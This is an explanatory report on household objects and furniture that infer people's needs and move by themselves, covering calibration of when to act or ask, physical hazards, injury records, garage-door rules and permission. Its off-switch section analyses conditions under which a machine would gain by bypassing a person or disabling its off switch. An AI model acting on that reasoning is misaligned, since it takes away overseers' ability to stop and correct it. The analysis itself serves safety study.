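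Derner's results show that confidence estimates calibrated in one setting can be badly off in another. A common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the votes. But the ten answers were unanimous on 74 to 98 percent of the calibration items, depending on the model, so the count revealed little about degrees of doubt. For the open model Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, 38 of 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong on household instructions, though some of the labels are debatable. In two other settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 such votes were right.

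Based on the household data, a unanimous vote meant "clear" an estimated 88.6 percent of the time. The table of penalties required 89.3 percent, so the robot would have asked about every clear instruction, in every setting. Derner's full method avoids this by adding the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and fitting the combination to 432 labelled household instructions.

In tests with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step, the full method executed none of 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted person insisted. It was also more hesitant, executing 72 percent of clear household instructions, compared with 92 percent when the model just chose an action. Outside the household setting, stating the penalties in the prompt did about as well as the full method for four of the six configurations, and so did a conformal rule applied to the votes. The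 tests used only text, so no robot carried out the actions.

A result of none out of 142 is also limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 2.1 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system is wrong at most once in 1,000 times, the limit for the knife, would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

Some uncertainties aren't worth asking about. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear kitchen tasks, and sorts the ambiguous ones by whether they depend on the person's preferences, on common sense or on safety. Only the person can settle a preference, but a question about common sense mostly wastes their time. Derner, who took test items from *AmbiK*, left out choices between interchangeable pieces of tableware because a sensible assistant would just pick one.

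*PACT* (2026) accounts for the nuisance of questions in its score by dividing accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90 percent of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, the same as one that is right 60 percent of the time and never asks. That may be a fair exchange for napkins but would be absurd for knives, and the score treats both cases the same because it doesn't include *C*.

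Waiting gets less attention than asking. According to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), research on robots that answer questions about their surroundings has mostly assumed that they should answer every question. Liu and colleagues found with their robot arm that an explicit option to wait doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Why a machine might let itself be stopped

People need to be able to stop a system that can be wrong about what they want, but a machine built to achieve a goal may have a reason to prevent them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that the right kind of uncertainty removes that reason. It uses an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine both aim at what is good for the person, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

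In the game, the machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person stop it. If the napkin is wanted with 90 percent probability, acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and switching off is worth 0. Announcing is worth 0.9 if the person allows every wanted action and stops every unwanted one, so the machine gains 0.4 by leaving the person able to stop it. This is the earlier calculation for asking, with the penalty for asking set to zero. In general, the gain over the best alternative is the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*C*, which is never negative and is above zero whenever the action might be either good or bad.

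The argument is attractive because nobody has to add a rule that the machine must accept being switched off. Being stopped is evidence that the action was bad. But the argument assumes that the machine's only aim is the person's good, that its uncertainty about that good is realistic, that the person judges the proposed action correctly, and that waiting for their decision has no downside.

People make mistakes, which quickly weakens the incentive. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, announcing the napkin is worth 0.9(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*. Once *e* passes about 31 percent, the machine does better by bypassing the person. At 99 percent certainty, an error rate of 4 percent is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the same tension remains even if people err mostly when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool,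 which should not offer the toddler an off switch, and the same concern applies in homes with toddlers.

The machine's model of the person may also be wrong. If the model assigns zero probability to the napkin being unwanted, the machine gains nothing from the off switch, and the slightest human error then makes ignoring the switch the better choice by its calculations. But a machine that is too uncertain about what people want will defer constantly and be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses the need to balance too little uncertainty against too much. Vision-language models are often overconfident, so too little uncertainty seems the more likely problem in a room that runs on them.

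A third difficulty is that the person may not see what the machine sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person observes everything, and finds that this gives the machine new incentives to disable the switch. A ceiling camera might show a pan about to slide off the counter behind the cook, who sees only a trivet setting off for no apparent reason and stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their result depends on the person's decision being the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources, such as a room full of cameras, might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

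The threshold will be too low if *C* leaves out some harms. An unwanted movement might usually do a harm of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9 percent. If one unwanted movement in 10,000 also causes an injury with a harm of 10,000, the average harm is 1.1 and the threshold should be 52 percent. A system using the lower threshold would act far too readily even if its probabilities were perfect. The threshold is also too low if *C* counts only harm to the cook and a child is sitting on the floor. The system's uncertainty about the cook's preferences won't protect the child, and the cook may not press the switch in time. The formula also leaves out accidents during wanted help. If moving a knife has an expected harm greater than *B* even when the cook wants it moved, no probability justifies the movement. This is a reason to set fixed limits on motion that apply whatever the system infers.

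The off-switch argument describes a machine that chooses by calculating expected utility. Nothing in the published account of Object Agents suggests that it works this way, and a stop button in a kitchen should work whatever the machine calculates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes part of the way towards this within the theory. Its model treats the instruction to shut down as separate from the person's other preferences, and requires that the machine neither block the shutdown nor cause it.

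### Small first movements

Horvitz's design principles include limiting the consequences of wrong guesses, making it easy to end the service, and "doing less" when the system's inference is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The equivalent for a trivet is to roll 10 centimetres out of its place and pause.

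A simple calculation strongly supports this. Say the first 10 centimetres carry a penalty of 0.2 if the movement is unwanted, and none if it is wanted, because the trivet had to cover them anyway. If people always stop a movement they don't want, starting has an expected value of *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), which is better than waiting once *p* passes 0.17. Starting is also better than asking aloud, which carries a penalty of 0.2 every time, and better than carrying out the whole movement at once for every *p* below 1.

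People may not always catch an unwanted start. A cook with their back turned may not notice the trivet, and a system that treats silence as agreement will carry on. If people catch only 70 percent of unwanted starts and each one they miss has the full cost of 4, the average cost of an unwanted start is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.34, and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.57. A safer rule is to stay paused unless the person responds, but this is slower, and a cook holding a hot tray may not be able to wait.

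An object that can reverse its movement can't always undo the effect. A trivet can return to its place, but the glass it knocked over stays broken, and a moving knife may cut someone's hand in the first 10 centimetres of its path. A shelf that folds out of the wall can fold back in safely until someone puts a bag on it or leans on it. After that, folding in is more dangerous than folding out.

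## Physical hazards of moving before the person does

The harm *C* in the action threshold has so far been an invented number. For a moving object, the real harm depends on how the object can hurt someone and has little to do with what the system inferred. A moving knife, for example, can cut a person just as deeply when the system has correctly inferred that they want to slice bread.

A moving object can hit someone, or trap part of their body against a wall or counter or between two of its own parts. Trapping is often worse, because pressure on the chest or neck continues until the person is freed. A stool that has moved into a dark hallway and stopped can trip someone. Tall furniture can tip over, blades can cut, and hot trays and drinks can burn or scald.

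Near heat, even a small movement can be dangerous. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall List* for autumn 2026 includes a countertop oven whose door can close when someone bumps it. The door has no motor, but it can burn a person who is taking out hot food. In the same few weeks, the list gained three models of tall dresser that can fall on children unless the owner anchors them to a wall. A cabinet that has to roll around a room can't be anchored this way.

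### A mug and a cabinet at the same speed

An obvious way to compare moving objects is by their energy of motion, ½*mv*². Take a 0.3 kg mug and a 60 kg cabinet, both moving at 0.3 metres per second, which is slower than a stroll:

- mug: ½ × 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.0135 J
- cabinet: ½ × 60 × 0.3² = 2.7 J

The mug would gain as much energy by falling about half a centimetre. The cabinet has 200 times as much, the same as a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 28 centimetres. It would be misleading to conclude from these figures that the mug is harmless or that the cabinet could do no more than bruise a shin.

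The mug is dangerous because it holds hot coffee. If half its weight is coffee at 80 °C, the coffee gives off about 28,000 J as it cools to skin temperature, roughly two million times the energy of the mug's movement. Only part of that heat would reach anyone's skin, but the coffee could spill if the mug simply rolled off the counter or stopped where someone was lowering an elbow.

The cabinet's figure covers only the energy it brings to the collision, but its motor may keep pushing afterwards. If the cabinet stalls with someone's leg pinned against a wall, it has no energy of motion, but the leg is still under load. If the motor is strong enough, the wheels' grip limits that force. With all the weight on driven wheels, the limit is *F* = *μmg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *m* is the mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For *μ* = 0.5, the cabinet can push with about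 290 newtons, the weight of a 30 kg child, and the mug's base with 1.5 newtons. A shelf fixed to a wall has no wheels to slip, so it can push as hard as its motor and frame allow.

Motors in furniture can be far stronger than their job requires. In March 2018, Ateeq Rafiq, 24, became trapped under a powered footrest while looking for his keys at a cinema in Birmingham, England, and died of his injuries. According to the BBC's *Vue cinema chain fined £750,000 over seat crush death*, the force on him was equal to the weight of three-quarters of a tonne, about 25 times the cabinet's push. The inquest also heard that the chair lacked a bar that would have let people free him by hand.

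Birmingham City Council's *Vue cinema chain fined £750,000 following foot-rest fatality* (2021), the prosecutor's account, traces the fault to seats that the chain had moved from another site. Some had the wrong actuator, the part that drives the footrest. This type pulled the footrest down, and nobody could raise it manually. Inspectors found the wrong type in 15 of the 141 powered seats in three of the cinema's screens. The company accepted that a risk assessment would have caught the fault.

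That seat did not infer needs, but the accident is relevant to furniture that does, because a strong motor, a gap a person can get into and the lack of a manual release are just as dangerous in such furniture. It would also be hard to tell from a ceiling camera's images that someone crouching beside a seat is looking for his keys.

Raised objects also have energy because of their height, which the formula for energy of motion leaves out. CPSC's *Ningbo Tianqi Electronic Recalls FUFU&GAGA Murphy Wall Beds* (2025) concerns a fold-away bed with a 98 kg frame that can fall on people during assembly. If the frame's centre of gravity drops by a metre, it releases about 960 J, roughly 350 times the rolling cabinet's energy. A shape-changing wall that holds heavy parts overhead would have this kind of energy even when still.

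Height also affects how easily the cabinet tips. Suppose it is 40 centimetres deep and its centre of gravity is 90 centimetres above the floor. For it to topple forwards, its centre of gravity has to rise by √(0.9² + 0.2²) − 0.9 metres, or about 2.2 centimetres, to pass over the front edge. That takes 13 J, so a cabinet moving with 2.7 J of kinetic energy should rock but not topple if its wheels hit a raised floorboard. A child hanging from an open drawer could easily supply the rest of the energy needed to topple it.

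### What anticipation adds

Someone who presses a button knows that something is about to move, and usually what and where. When a system acts first, the person doesn't have that knowledge. The system also tends to bring the object closer to the person, because a trivet is useful only where the tray is about to land, and a shelf only where someone is about to put down a bag. Better prediction reduces unwanted movements, but it doesn't by itself make the system safe, because it also sends moving objects more often to where a person's hands are going.

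A system can infer a person's intent correctly and still cause harm when it acts. The cook wants the trivet beside the stove, but as the trivet takes the shortest route there, it pushes a full glass of tea off the counter. A higher action threshold would not have prevented the spill, because the cook did want the trivet there. The planner needed the glass's position to route the trivet around it.

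When the system infers the wrong intent, the consequences depend on what the person is actually doing. Someone halfway into a chair looks much like someone halfway out of it. If the system infers that a man is getting up and rolls the chair back to give him room, but he is sitting down, he lands on the floor. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* addresses some of these cases with a rule in its prompt that if a person is holding or touching an object, the robot can't act on it until they set it down. The rule would protect a mug in someone's hand, but not a chair that someone is about to touch, and it works only if the model can tell from the cameras who is touching what. The prompt also suggests putting away things the person appears to have finished using, which might include a mug they have put down between sips.

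A correct inference can be out of date by the time the object moves. The cook might carry the tray towards the counter, then remember the free burner and turn back across the trivet's path. In the tests by Patel and Chernova, the simulated user responds to an unwanted move in whatever way saves effort, which sometimes means putting the object back. In a real kitchen, a person doing this could grab an object while its motor is still running. Counting extra movements does not measure that risk.

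The delay between the last image and the movement makes these hazards worse. The delay is roughly 1 second for ProAgent and 15 seconds for the closed models that Yang and colleagues reached over a network. A person walking briskly covers 1.6 metres in 1 second and 24 metres in 15 seconds. After 1 second, they could be anywhere in a circle with an area of *π* × 1.6², or about 8 square metres, which is the floor area of a small kitchen. After 15 seconds, they could have crossed the kitchen several times or left the house. The system's inference that they are making dinner may still be correct, but the image is no longer useful for locating them. A cabinet that starts moving based on an old image and continues at 30 centimetres per second without a new one travels 4.5 metres in 15 seconds.

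The person at risk may also be someone the system isn't trying to help, such as a toddler standing under a shelf as it unfolds for an adult with groceries. Counters and tables can hide children from some camera angles, and children may treat a moving object as a toy. Pets are another moving obstacle. Forrester, in *Dog-Item-Related Falls Affecting the Lower Extremity*, writes that US emergency departments treat tens of thousands of dog-related falls each year, some of which involve gates, beds or toys. This is probably the nearest record for tripping over something small that turns up underfoot, but most dogs get out of the way, and the record gives no basis for estimating how often people would trip over a robotic stool.

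Some injuries could happen after the machine has stopped, because people reach for familiar things without looking. If a system moves a knife 20 centimetres to the left, into the spoon's usual place, while the cook is watching a pan, the cook may reach for the spoon and grab the blade. Limits on speed and force would not prevent this injury. The system may have moved the knife slowly, gently and far from anyone, and the cook is hurt because they think the spoon is still there.

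Finally, help can fail after people have come to depend on it. A cook who has found a trivet under the tray fifty times may stop looking down. Say the trivet arrives with probability *r*, and the cook fails to check a fraction *n* of the time. The chance of putting a hot tray on something else without looking is then

(1 − *r*) × *n*

A system can become more dangerous for a while as it becomes more reliable, because the person using it becomes less alert. Suppose a trivet arrives 80 percent of the time, which keeps the cook alert, so the chance that the cook doesn't look (*n*) is 10 percent. The risk is then 2 percent. If the trivet's reliability improves to 95 percent and the cook relaxes until *n* is 70 percent, the risk rises to 3.5 percent. It falls again only when failures become very rare. At *r* = 99.9 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent even if the cook never looks.

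People also come to depend on safety devices, and these wear out. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards issued a notice about Honda's Miimo robotic lawn mower, whose obstacle sensor can stick after repeated contact with obstacles and then fail to detect them. An owner who has seen the mower turn away from the same tree all summer may still rely on the sensor when it fails.

### People who cannot step aside

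A cabinet that moves slowly is less safe for people who also move slowly. Suppose it sweeps a path 60 centimetres wide. Ignoring body width, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses that path in under 0.4 seconds, while the cabinet advances 11 centimetres. Someone using a walking frame at 0.4 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds, while the cabinet advances 45 centimetres. The cabinet needs to start braking much earlier for the person with the frame, who may also fall from a push that others would barely notice.

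A wheelchair user can't step sideways or over an obstacle. Many powered chairs steer the way the trivet does, so they have to turn before they can get out of a moving object's path. The user's feet are often furthest forward, so a low cabinet would hit them first. If a hot drink spills in their lap, they may be unable to stand up, and a person with reduced feeling in their legs may not notice the burn at once. If a cabinet stalls in a hallway, a wheelchair user may not be able to get past it to reach a door, a phone or the cabinet's own stop switch.

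People who see poorly often rely on things staying where they put them, so a moved object is a much greater hazard to them. A white cane sweeping the floor would probably hit a stool but could pass under a shelf that has folded out at chest height.

A small first movement followed by a pause protects only people who notice an unwanted start and can stop it. Someone who can't see the movement, can't reach the switch or doesn't understand what is happening may rarely stop it. Each unwanted start then does as much harm as it would without the pause, so the threshold for moving the napkin goes back up to 0.8. The software may also be least accurate for these same people, as *SAFER-Activities* found for wheelchair users.

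Objects without motors can trap and kill people. The CPSC cited three deaths when it told people to stop using 285,000 portable bed rails for adults, which can trap someone against the mattress or within the rail. An adjustable bed that raises a sleeper's head because they seem uncomfortable could change the gap beside such a rail while they are lying next to it.

These are also the people with the most to gain. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Brenda Marquis, who uses a powered wheelchair and cares for her husband Brian, who has dementia and a brain injury. They couldn't find enough home care and are now trying a wheeled robot from the University of New Hampshire, which comes out several times a day to remind Brian to eat, drink or exercise. It asks whether he wants to exercise before it starts the video, and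 the story mentions no injury. But a household with little other help is likely to rely heavily on such a machine, so a missed reminder or a breakdown could matter more there than in a home where someone else would notice.

### The nearest injury records

There appears to be no public record of an injury from a system that infers needs and moves objects or furniture by itself. This is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone has lived with such a system. Injury records for other household machines can show what kinds of injury are possible, but not how often these systems would cause them.

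Recliners are the closest match for folding furniture. CPSC has warned of eight deaths since 1980 among children between one and five years old. The children were apparently climbing or playing on the leg rest of a reclined chair, and their heads went into the gap between the leg rest and the seat as their weight pushed the leg rest down, closing the gap without a motor. The industry agreed to fit new chairs with a device that narrows the opening, and in a later recall CPSC asked owners to report other chairs with a gap of more than 5 inches (13 centimetres). A shelf that folds out of a wall would have the same geometry, whatever makes it fold.

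Recalls of powered furniture are mostly for faults other than unexpected movement. CPSC's *Havertys Recalls Concord Dual Power Recliner Chairs Due to Fall Hazard* (2023) does involve movement, because the mechanism in about 930 chairs can bend, and the back can come off, if someone puts weight on the back while the chair returns upright. A recliner from the children's furniture brand Babyletto was recalled because its USB port could overheat. Three recalls of adjustable beds were also for faults other than unexpected movement. CPSC's *Customatic Beds Recalls Adjustable Beds Due to Electric Shock Hazard* (2017) covers about 50,000 beds with outlets that might be wrongly wired. CPSC's *Adjustable Mattress Bases Recalled by Leggett & Platt Due to Fire Hazard* followed 29 complaints of overheating, with no injuries. *Class 2 Device Recall Craftmatic Model 1 Base for Dual Bed Configurations* (2022),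 from the US medical device regulator, FDA, concerns paired beds that can slip apart.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the person lying on an adjustable bed normally holds the control, so they know when it will move and can let go. Recalls also usually address defective products. A table with no faulty parts could still cause an accident by rolling to the wrong person, or to the right person ten seconds late, and that accident might never appear in a list of recalls.

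A robot vacuum is a better comparison for a rolling trivet or stool because it moves around people who aren't paying attention to it. In 2015 one caught the hair of a 52-year-old woman in South Korea who was asleep on the floor. Digital Trends' *Woman rescued by the fire department after robot vacuum attack* attributes the accident to the vacuum's programmed routine, and The Robot Report adds that it ran for more than a minute after catching her hair. Firefighters freed her, and she lost only a few strands. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, but the vacuum's design apparently did not allow for it. A proactive system might recognise a sleeper and stay away, or it might infer that she wanted a blanket and move an object towards her.

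Robotic lawn mowers have the added hazard of blades. CPSC (2008) recalled about 530 LawnBott mowers because the blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine, and because a foot could get past the shield. People naturally pick up a machine that goes wrong, so any moving base that carries a dangerous tool would have to be safe to lift. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) concerns batteries that can overheat, and Object Agents' bases also carry batteries.

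The published evidence on newer home robots and humanoids consists mostly of anecdotes and warnings. In September 2026, Mala Bhargava wrote in an opinion column for Mint that a humanoid had lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing, collapsed on its back and thrashed about until staff pinned it down and switched it off. She mentions no injury, but people at home might not be strong enough to hold the robot down. ABC News warns that a humanoid could injure people with limited mobility if it trips and falls. A trivet can't fall on anyone like that, but people also need to be able to switch it off if it loses its connection, especially since Object Agents' bases take their commands over Bluetooth.

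### Garage doors in the United States

Automatic garage doors have the longest and clearest record of deaths among household objects that move under power, mostly of children caught under a closing door. CPSC's early response was to advise parents to lock the remote control in the car's glove compartment and keep the wall switch out of children's reach. By April 1989, it had counted 36 deaths since 1982. CPSC's *36 Children Fatalities* (1989) describes a "garage door game" in which children pressed the button and then darted under the closing door.

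Many garage door openers already had some protection, but it was often inadequate. According to CPSC's *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers*, some old models stopped when they hit something but did not reverse, which would leave the door resting on a child. Others had a reversing device that could fail because of age, poor installation or poor maintenance.

Congress then made reversal compulsory through a 1990 law, which required all residential openers manufactured from January 1991 to meet a standard written by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private product-testing organisation. According to CPSC (1991), a closing door has to reverse within two seconds of touching a 2-inch block on the floor. If the opener detects that the door hasn't closed fully, the door has to reopen within 30 seconds of starting down. Pressing the button again has to stop a closing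 door, and there must be a way to disconnect the motor by hand, like the release that Rafiq's seat lacked.

A door that reversed only after contact still hit the child first. CPSC's *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992) therefore added a requirement for openers made from 1993. Manufacturers could fit a sensor on the edge of the door or an "electric eye", a light beam that detects an obstruction without touching it. They could instead make the door close only while someone held down a button on the wall, and go back up if that person let go.

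Hooper (2003), in *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents*, gives the best figures for how deaths changed. CPSC received reports of 62 deaths of children under 15 between March 1982 and November 1996, about 4.2 a year, and four between December 1996 and December 2001, about 0.8 a year. This large fall is consistent with an effect of the rules, but the counts include only reported deaths and don't account for how many doors were in use. Years of warnings to parents may also have contributed. Some reports also arrive late, and CPSC learned of twelve injuries from before December 1996 only after that date. A later CPSC notice, *Non-Reversing Automatic Garage Door Openers Are a Hazard*, gives a total of about 73 deaths since 1982, about seven more than Hooper's two periods combined.

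Whether an automatic door reverses can depend on what it hits. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), published in *Pediatrics*, reports tests of 50 openers on a block of wood and on a child-sized resuscitation mannequin lying on its back. Forty-four reversed on the wood but only 30 on the mannequin, so at least 14 passed with the wood and failed with the mannequin. A likely reason is that a soft body gives way, so the force builds up more slowly than it does against wood. The researchers suggested that owners test their doors with a large roll of paper towels. A test of moving furniture that used only rigid obstacles could miss the same problem.

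Later accidents happened when the protection failed or didn't cover the situation. Hooper found at least five incidents in which the reversing mechanism failed, including two deaths, and at least six involving broken or loose springs. In two others, one of them fatal, the electric eye was 21 inches above the floor instead of 4 to 6, so a small child could be under the beam. A father had installed one of these eyes himself.

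CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2007) describes another group of accidents, in which a child crawled under a partly open door and got stuck. A bystander trying to help then pressed the button, expecting the door to rise, but it came down and squeezed the child further. UL changed its standard in response, and CPSC adopted the changes. CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004) explains that, under the 1990 law, changes to UL's entrapment rules become part of the federal rule unless the Commission objects within 30 days. This lets regulators respond to new kinds of accidents without a new act of Congress each time.

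The reversal rule works regardless of why the door is closing. Its premise is that someone will eventually close the door on a child, and it requires the door to respond safely when they do. The same approach could protect people from a system that has misread their intentions, and it would work equally well whether the mistake came from a camera, a language model or a person who changed their mind.

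Furniture that chooses its own route is harder to make safe than a garage door. The door moves along one track and ends at one line on the floor, so one beam and one test block cover most of the danger. A rolling cabinet can trap someone against any wall, table or other cabinet in the room. Reversing is also safer for a door because the space above it is normally empty, but a cabinet that backs away from one person's foot may roll into someone behind it.

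## Permission, warning and control for the people in the room

When somebody presses a button to close a garage door, the press also gives permission for the door to move. A proactive system acts without a button press, so it needs permission from another source. Inferring a need doesn't provide that permission, however certain the inference is.

Suppose a man takes a tablet at eight every evening. To remember whether he has taken it, he keeps the bottle by the kettle beforehand and moves it to the windowsill afterwards. One evening, he is still in his armchair at ten past eight. The system correctly infers that he needs the tablet and rolls the bottle over to him. He takes one and leaves the bottle on the side table. At nine he can't tell from the bottle whether he has had his dose, and he may take a second. Only he knew what the bottle's position meant, so only he could have approved moving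 it.

A guest's bag in a dark hallway is a similar case. Someone will probably trip over it, so there is a real need to move it. But the bag may hold a laptop or insulin, the guest will look for it where she left it, and she hasn't agreed to have it moved. The system can tell people that the bag is in the way and leave it there.

Permission works better as a separate condition than as part of the action threshold. The system then acts only if the probability of a need is above the threshold and someone entitled to allow that kind of action has done so. If missing permission were just another harm added to *C*, a big enough benefit could outweigh it, and the system would be making a decision that belonged to the guest.

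Friends slide each other's cups away from the table's edge without asking, but they rely on habits that both have learned, and the owner of the cup can complain. In an emergency, such as a toddler running towards a counter with a knife at its edge, few parents would want the system to wait for an answer, but they can give permission for that case in advance. If the system were instead allowed to move things without permission whenever it inferred an emergency, it would also do so on every false alarm. Real emergencies are so rare that most of the movements allowed this way would probably be unwanted.

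### Permission given in advance

People don't want to be asked before every small action, so a household can give standing permissions, each naming an action, an object and a person. For example, permission to roll a trivet along the counter for one cook doesn't let the system move a knife, roll the trivet along the dining table or act for the cook's son. Ten actions, 40 objects and four people make 1,600 combinations, so a household would have to group them and forbid anything it hadn't listed. The table gives some possible rules.

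| Movement | Standing permission | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a trivet along the counter | Whenever its path is clear | Anyone who cooks there |
| Moving a shared chair | Only when nobody is near it | Everyone who lives there |
| Moving a knife back from the edge | Only when nobody can reach it | Every adult in the home |
| Moving medicine | None, so ask each time | The person who takes it |
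| Moving a guest's bag | None, so mention the bag instead | The guest |

People seem willing to write such rules. In Gonzalez and colleagues' trial of the robotic wall, one participant told the wall to reset any column that had nothing on it. Another suggested that shelves retract whenever someone removes an object. The researchers point out that a person who takes a plant off a shelf to water it at the sink wants the shelf to stay. So even when people write the rules, the system still has to infer whether a rule's purpose applies.

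People may also feel more in control when they write the rules. A course project page from the University of Washington summarises a study in which people rated their sense of control over different robots. Robots that acted autonomously on the user's own instructions ranked second, behind robots that the user controlled fully. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of participants, so it is only weak evidence that standing permission preserves some of the sense of control people would have if asked each time.

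Who can give permission depends on the place. In a shared home, it makes sense for owners to decide about their belongings and for everyone who uses a room to be able to veto what moves through it. In a hospital, a thirsty patient may want the water jug closer, but a nurse may have moved it away because the patient must fast before surgery. The staff decide about the jug, but they can't consent on the patient's behalf to a machine rearranging her glasses and phone. An employer can let the office chairs tidy themselves at night, but employees who agree to more than that may agree only because they don't dare to refuse.

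Another problem is that the person who permits a movement may not be the person it affects. Before the trial, Gonzalez and colleagues held four three-hour workshops with 20 graduate students who had experience in architecture or design. One of them warned that the owners of shape-changing public benches could fold them away at night to stop homeless people sleeping on them. The participants liked personalisation in private homes but were uneasy about it in shared and public places.

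### Whether trust in a mug survives the wheels

Violet Han, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says the lab chose everyday objects "because users already trust them" and hopes that new capabilities will increase that trust. This argument works only if people still trust an object once it has wheels and moves by itself, and if the moving object deserves that trust.

People trust a mug to hold coffee and to stay where they put it, because the mugs they have used all their lives have done both. But a mug with wheels can move, so that experience is no longer evidence that it will stay put. If people still trust it to stay put, that could be worse than losing their trust, because the cook will go on reaching for it without looking.

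Remarks in the workshops suggest that an object's appearance can lead people to trust it more than its mechanism justifies. One participant said that the softness of the wall's rounded shelf made them worry less, although the shelf's shape has no bearing on how hard the motor can push. Another said that they could not trust the wall again after it had knocked even the tiniest thing out of place.

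Participants in the later trial were more forgiving. The operator sometimes deliberately responded late or put shelves at the wrong height, and participants said afterwards that this had not frustrated them. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the errors were minor and easy to correct. But these participants had asked for a shelf, and they might react differently to one that nobody asked for.

The best reply to the objection is that a moving object should be compared with a large general-purpose robot, not with a stationary mug. In a talk abstract, Ion presents familiar objects as an alternative to such robots. A rolling trivet can do far less than a humanoid, people know what it is for, and they can hold it still with a finger. They need to trust it only within narrow limits, and they could learn a new rule about how an object behaves, such as that the mug turns its handle towards them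 and never does anything else.

This is a good argument for small machines with few movements, but a weaker one for familiar machines. A plain box on wheels that carries napkins would have the same advantages without looking like something that stays still.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would give some households a moving trivet and others an unfamiliar-looking device that does the same job, moves the same way and makes the same errors. They would set the reliability at 80 percent in some homes and 99 percent in others, and record for several weeks how often people look before putting down a hand or a hot tray. If people with the familiar trivet check more often when it is less reliable, their trust depends on its reliability, which supports Han's argument. If they check equally rarely at both levels while people with the unfamiliar device adjust to its reliability, familiarity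 is making them careless. Asking people how much they trust each object would not settle this, because high trust is appropriate only if the object is reliable.

### Warnings from something that should be invisible

Carnegie Mellon University calls Object Agents unobtrusive because the user doesn't ask the objects to do anything, and Ion hopes for technology so well assimilated that it becomes "almost invisible". But a warning works only if somebody notices it. Workshop participants faced the same conflict. Many liked the wall's ability to flatten and disappear more than anything else about how it looked, but early in the trial that followed, a shelf came out abruptly, and one participant flinched and said it felt like an attack.

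The conflict is smaller if "unobtrusive" means undemanding, because a system can make it obvious that something is about to move without requiring people to do anything. But people stop listening to frequent warnings, and at ProAgent's rate of unmatched responses, a chime before each one would sound needlessly every five or six minutes. Movement that people can understand by watching it avoids this problem because it makes no noise and needs no reply.

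*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early.

A robot hand might be about to fetch one of two mugs that stand 40 centimetres apart. The hand starts 60 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. Its planner has chosen the right-hand mug, and a person watching has to work out which mug it will fetch. The earlier formula for efficient paths also describes how this person infers the robot's goal, with the roles reversed.

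Suppose *β*, which sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal, is 0.2 per centimetre, and both mugs are equally likely at first. If the hand goes straight towards the right-hand mug, its first 20 centimetres include a detour of 5.5 centimetres relative to a direct reach for the left-hand mug. The odds in favour of the right-hand mug are then exp(0.2 × 5.5), or about 3 to 1, so the observer is 75 percent sure. If the hand instead sets off at 45 degrees to the right, the detour after 20 centimetres is 13.9 centimetres for the left-hand mug and 3.0 for the right-hand one. The odds are then exp(0.2 × 10.9), or about 9 to 1, and the observer is 90 percent sure. The straight path reaches 90 percent only after 32 centimetres. At 25 centimetres per second, the bent path reveals the target about half a second earlier and is 3 centimetres longer.

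Half a second is enough time to pull a hand back, but the bent path sweeps over more of the counter. It also helps only people who are watching, and it shows them where the movement is headed but not why.

A shelf that folds out of a wall can move along only one path, so it can't vary that path to signal what it will do next. Gonzalez and colleagues note that researchers have studied this kind of legibility well for robot arms and mobile robots, but a wall has no face or gaze to show what it is responding to. One of their participants wanted the wall to start moving slowly so that they would know it was following them, and several suggested subtle changes in lighting during the short delay before a shelf came out.

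Furniture can communicate through movement, without lights. In *Mechanical Ottoman*, Sirkin, Mok and colleagues (2015) had a footstool roll up to people who weren't expecting it and later prompt them to take their feet off. Most of the 20 participants in the laboratory study rested their feet on it, and those who did understood a brief lift and drop as a request to remove them. Several never put their feet up because the footstool seemed too much like a pet. People understood a movement that nobody had explained, but they also read things into it that could affect whether they used the furniture. The participants were also sitting down, and a cook carrying a hot tray has less attention for a trivet's movements.

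### Saying what is about to move

Speech can reach someone who is looking the other way. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a robot's planned movement into spoken sentences. The software receives a camera image and a list of points along the path, each with a time, position, speed and force. It splits the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the robot pauses for more than two seconds. Then it draws each piece onto the image, using colour to show speed and force. A vision-language model describes the pictures, and a second model writes one sentence for each piece, including anything the person should do, such as taking a bite.

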